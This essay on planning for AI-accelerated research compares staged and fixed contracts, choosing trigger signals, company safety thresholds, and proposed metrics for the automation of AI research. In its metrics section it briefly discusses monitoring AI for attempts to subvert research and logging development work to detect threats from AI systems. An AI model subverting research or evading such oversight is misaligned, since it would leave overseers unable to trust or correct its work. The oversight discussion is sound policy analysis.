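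The same experts gave 2030 as the median date for eight-hour tasks at that reliability, while superforecasters said 2028. Getting from 3.1 hours to 8 takes about 1.4 doublings (log₂(8/3.1)). Even if the figure doubled only every seven months, as METR's 50% measure did before the recent acceleration, a model would reach eight hours by early 2027.

Researchers who specialise in AI acceleration also underestimated it. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate is about 2 times, and its figures imply that AI's own contribution is a factor of roughly 1.7. Both are well above Greenblatt's range, though METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3 times. The size of the speed-up also surprised the AI Futures Project, which expects very fast progress.

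Widening the range of scenarios and avoiding commitments that make sense in only one of them is a better response to this poor track record than moving every forecast earlier. The misses mostly concern a single year and often a single company, so they are closer to one surprise than to several. People have also erred in the other direction, like the developers in METR's 2025 trial who thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

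### An 18-month programme under three scenarios

Suppose a public agency wants to rebuild its case management software. At today's productivity, a contractor would need 18 months and charge $9 million, or $3 million for each six months. The agency can sign a fixed contract for the whole job at a 10% discount, or $8.1 million. Or it can buy the work in three stages, with no discount and two reviews that cost $0.2 million each. In return, the contractor lowers the price of later stages if AI makes the work cheaper. All figures are illustrative.

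| Scenario | Probability | Price cut in stage 2 | Price cut in stage 3 | Staged cost | Fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress levels off | 30% | 5% | 10% | $8.95m | $8.10m |
| It continues at the present rate | 50% | 20% | 40% | $7.60m | $8.10m |
| It compounds | 20% | 25% | 60% | $6.85m | $8.10m |
| Weighted average | | | | $7.86m | $8.10m |

Prices fall a little even if progress levels off, because contractors are still learning to use existing models. Anthropic also expects major changes from today's models alone as more organisations adopt them. Compounding progress would make little difference to stage 2 because new models take time to reach a contractor and can't speed up approvals or interviews with staff.

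The staged plan costs about $0.25 million less on average. The agency can change one assumption at a time to see what this saving depends on.

If the agency rules out compounding and moves that 20% to the middle scenario, the staged plan costs $8.01 million and is still slightly cheaper than the fixed contract. The agency therefore doesn't need to settle whether AI progress will compound. If it instead shifts probability from the middle scenario to levelling off, the fixed contract becomes cheaper once levelling off reaches about 48%.

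The price cuts matter more. If they are half as large as the agency assumed, the fixed contract is cheaper in all three scenarios, even if AI progress compounds. Price cuts a sixth smaller than expected would eliminate the staged plan's advantage. So the agency's choice depends more on how much AI progress lowers the price of this job than on how fast AI improves.

The calculation leaves out the chance that the agency will want to cancel the programme. A change of government might end it, or a cheap commercial product might make it unnecessary. If the agency cancelled after the first review, it would have spent $3.2 million under the staged plan but could owe the full $8.1 million under the fixed contract. A 10% chance of cancelling lowers the expected cost of the staged plan by almost $0.5 million. With the smaller price cuts, the two plans would then have about the same expected cost.

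The agency could also combine them. It will in every scenario need clean data and realistic test cases, so it can commit to those now and do the rest of the work in stages.

### Choosing signals that change the plan

A signal is useful for planning if its likely values differ between scenarios, it arrives while there is still time to act, and it leads to a specific action. RE-Bench scores did not meet the first condition for the forecasters in METR's pilot, who expected high scores regardless of the scenario.

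The best signal for the agency is how much time the tools save on its own work. Before the first review, two similar teams could do the same sample of tasks, one with current tools and the other with the newest. The agency would compare total hours, including time spent checking and repairing the results. If the time saved varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, a trial of 20 tasks would have a margin of error of about 13 points (1.96 × 30/√20). That is too wide to distinguish a 20% saving from a 10% one. With 80 tasks, the margin falls to about 7 points.

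The agency can calculate the trigger in advance. Suppose the contractor will still offer 10% off the last two stages, for a fixed price of $5.4 million. If the price cut is c in stage 2 and twice that in stage 3, continuing in stages costs 6 − 9c + 0.2 million dollars, including the second review. The two options cost the same when

c = 0.8/9 ≈ 9%

If the trial points to a cut clearly below 9%, the agency should take the fixed price for the remaining year. If it points to a larger cut, the agency should continue in stages. If the result is too close to call, the agency would do better to choose whichever option is easier to reverse.

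Public benchmarks make poor triggers by comparison. Zinner notes that by the time scores rise faster, researchers have already done the work that produced the new models. Kinniment and colleagues found that the skills behind AI research are getting harder to measure, so a score that stops rising may only mean that the test has run out of difficult questions.

### The companies' own thresholds

AI companies have published their own triggers for extra precautions, including triggers for AI that speeds up or automates AI research. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026. The versions of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* compared here date from 2025. Companies revise these documents often, so planners should check the latest wording before relying on it.

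| Company | Faster research | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two years' worth of progress in one year, which the company observes or expects, with AI plausibly a substantial cause | A model that could replace all of its research staff at a competitive cost |
| OpenAI | "High": as useful as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | "Critical": a superhuman research agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
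| Google DeepMind | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |

A company could pass one of these thresholds and still be well short of another. OpenAI's "High" level concerns the help each researcher gets, while Anthropic states in its policy that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling progress. One of the two ways to reach OpenAI's "Critical" level is a fivefold speed-up, far more than METR found at Anthropic.

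The consequences of reaching a threshold differ too. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires stronger security at "High" and a halt to further development at "Critical" until the company has specified adequate safeguards. At its own threshold, Anthropic commits to pursue the relevant goals in its public safety roadmap, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Zinner says the company's plans include recording all critical AI development activity and using AI to search that record for threats from both people and AI systems. Anthropic's policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but the company says it can't commit to following them alone.

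On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its threshold. According to the filing Zinner quotes, the company based this judgment on its overall pace and its expectations for future models, not on the performance of its current ones. The day before, it had said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was only about that model.

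People with different access disagree about when Anthropic met the definition. METR thought it plausible that the mid-July models already did, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards "not yet". Cotra used the public evidence and concluded in November that the observed pace already met it.

It is sensible to let a company act on its expectations, because waiting for benchmark trends could delay precautions until after the risk has grown. But outsiders can't check expectations they haven't seen. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it redacted its forecasts from METR's report. A planner can reasonably take the statement as a sign that Anthropic, which has the best view of its own research, expects that research to speed up further. The statement is too vague, though, to justify any response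 more specific than a review of the plan.

### Metrics for the automation of AI research

More informative public signals would need better data. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 metrics, based on experiments, staff surveys, daily operations and company organisation. Some of them measure how much of the research AI does:

- **Capital share** is the percentage of research spending that goes on computing. It should rise if AI agents replace people, but it also rises when chips get more expensive or companies train larger models.
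- The distribution of computing power shows how much a company spends on running its own AI agents, compared with training and experiments.
- Permission lists record what AI systems may do without a person's approval.
- Compute efficiency is the yearly fall in the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance. It measures the pace of progress directly, whether people or AI caused it.

Other metrics concern what the paper calls the oversight gap, the difference between how much supervision AI research needs and how much it gets. Companies could track how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, how many defects people later find in its work, and how often it tries to subvert the research. If AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while its defect rate rose, that would be worrying even if neither change looked serious alone.

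In one published result of this kind, Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website and found that an automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of them before release. This is useful evidence about a new safeguard, but the review would have missed most of the bugs.

Much of this information is commercially sensitive. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of it confidentially and perhaps publish industry totals. Outside groups could estimate research headcount and computing power use from public sources. An organisation that uses AI but does not develop it can similarly track how long its staff spend reviewing AI work, how many errors they miss, and which actions its agents may take alone.

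### Errors in both directions

Planners overreact when they apply a number from one setting to another. A hospital or a law firm can't use the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported, or METR's estimate of a doubled pace, to predict how many people it will need next year. Cutting staff based on such a number is especially risky because the organisation may lose the people who could have caught the AI's mistakes.

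Another way to overreact is to pay now for flexibility that later models may make worthless, for example by buying an expensive system sold as "ready for AGI". A short contract usually offers more protection for less money.

Organisations often underreact because they rely on an old trial. One that tested a coding agent in early 2025 and found it useless has learned very little about the agents of late 2026, but it may not run another trial because of that first result. Repeating the same test every few months takes little effort and shows the trend in performance as well as the current level.

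An expert whose median date for AGI is 2050 may still see a sizeable chance of it in the 2030s, and AI that falls far short of AGI could change the cost of an 18-month project. Some planners also treat the median date as if nothing will happen before it. Others wait for proof that progress is compounding. If that proof comes from released models, it may arrive months after the laboratories started using better ones, and a customer with a three-year fixed contract will have to wait even longer to benefit.
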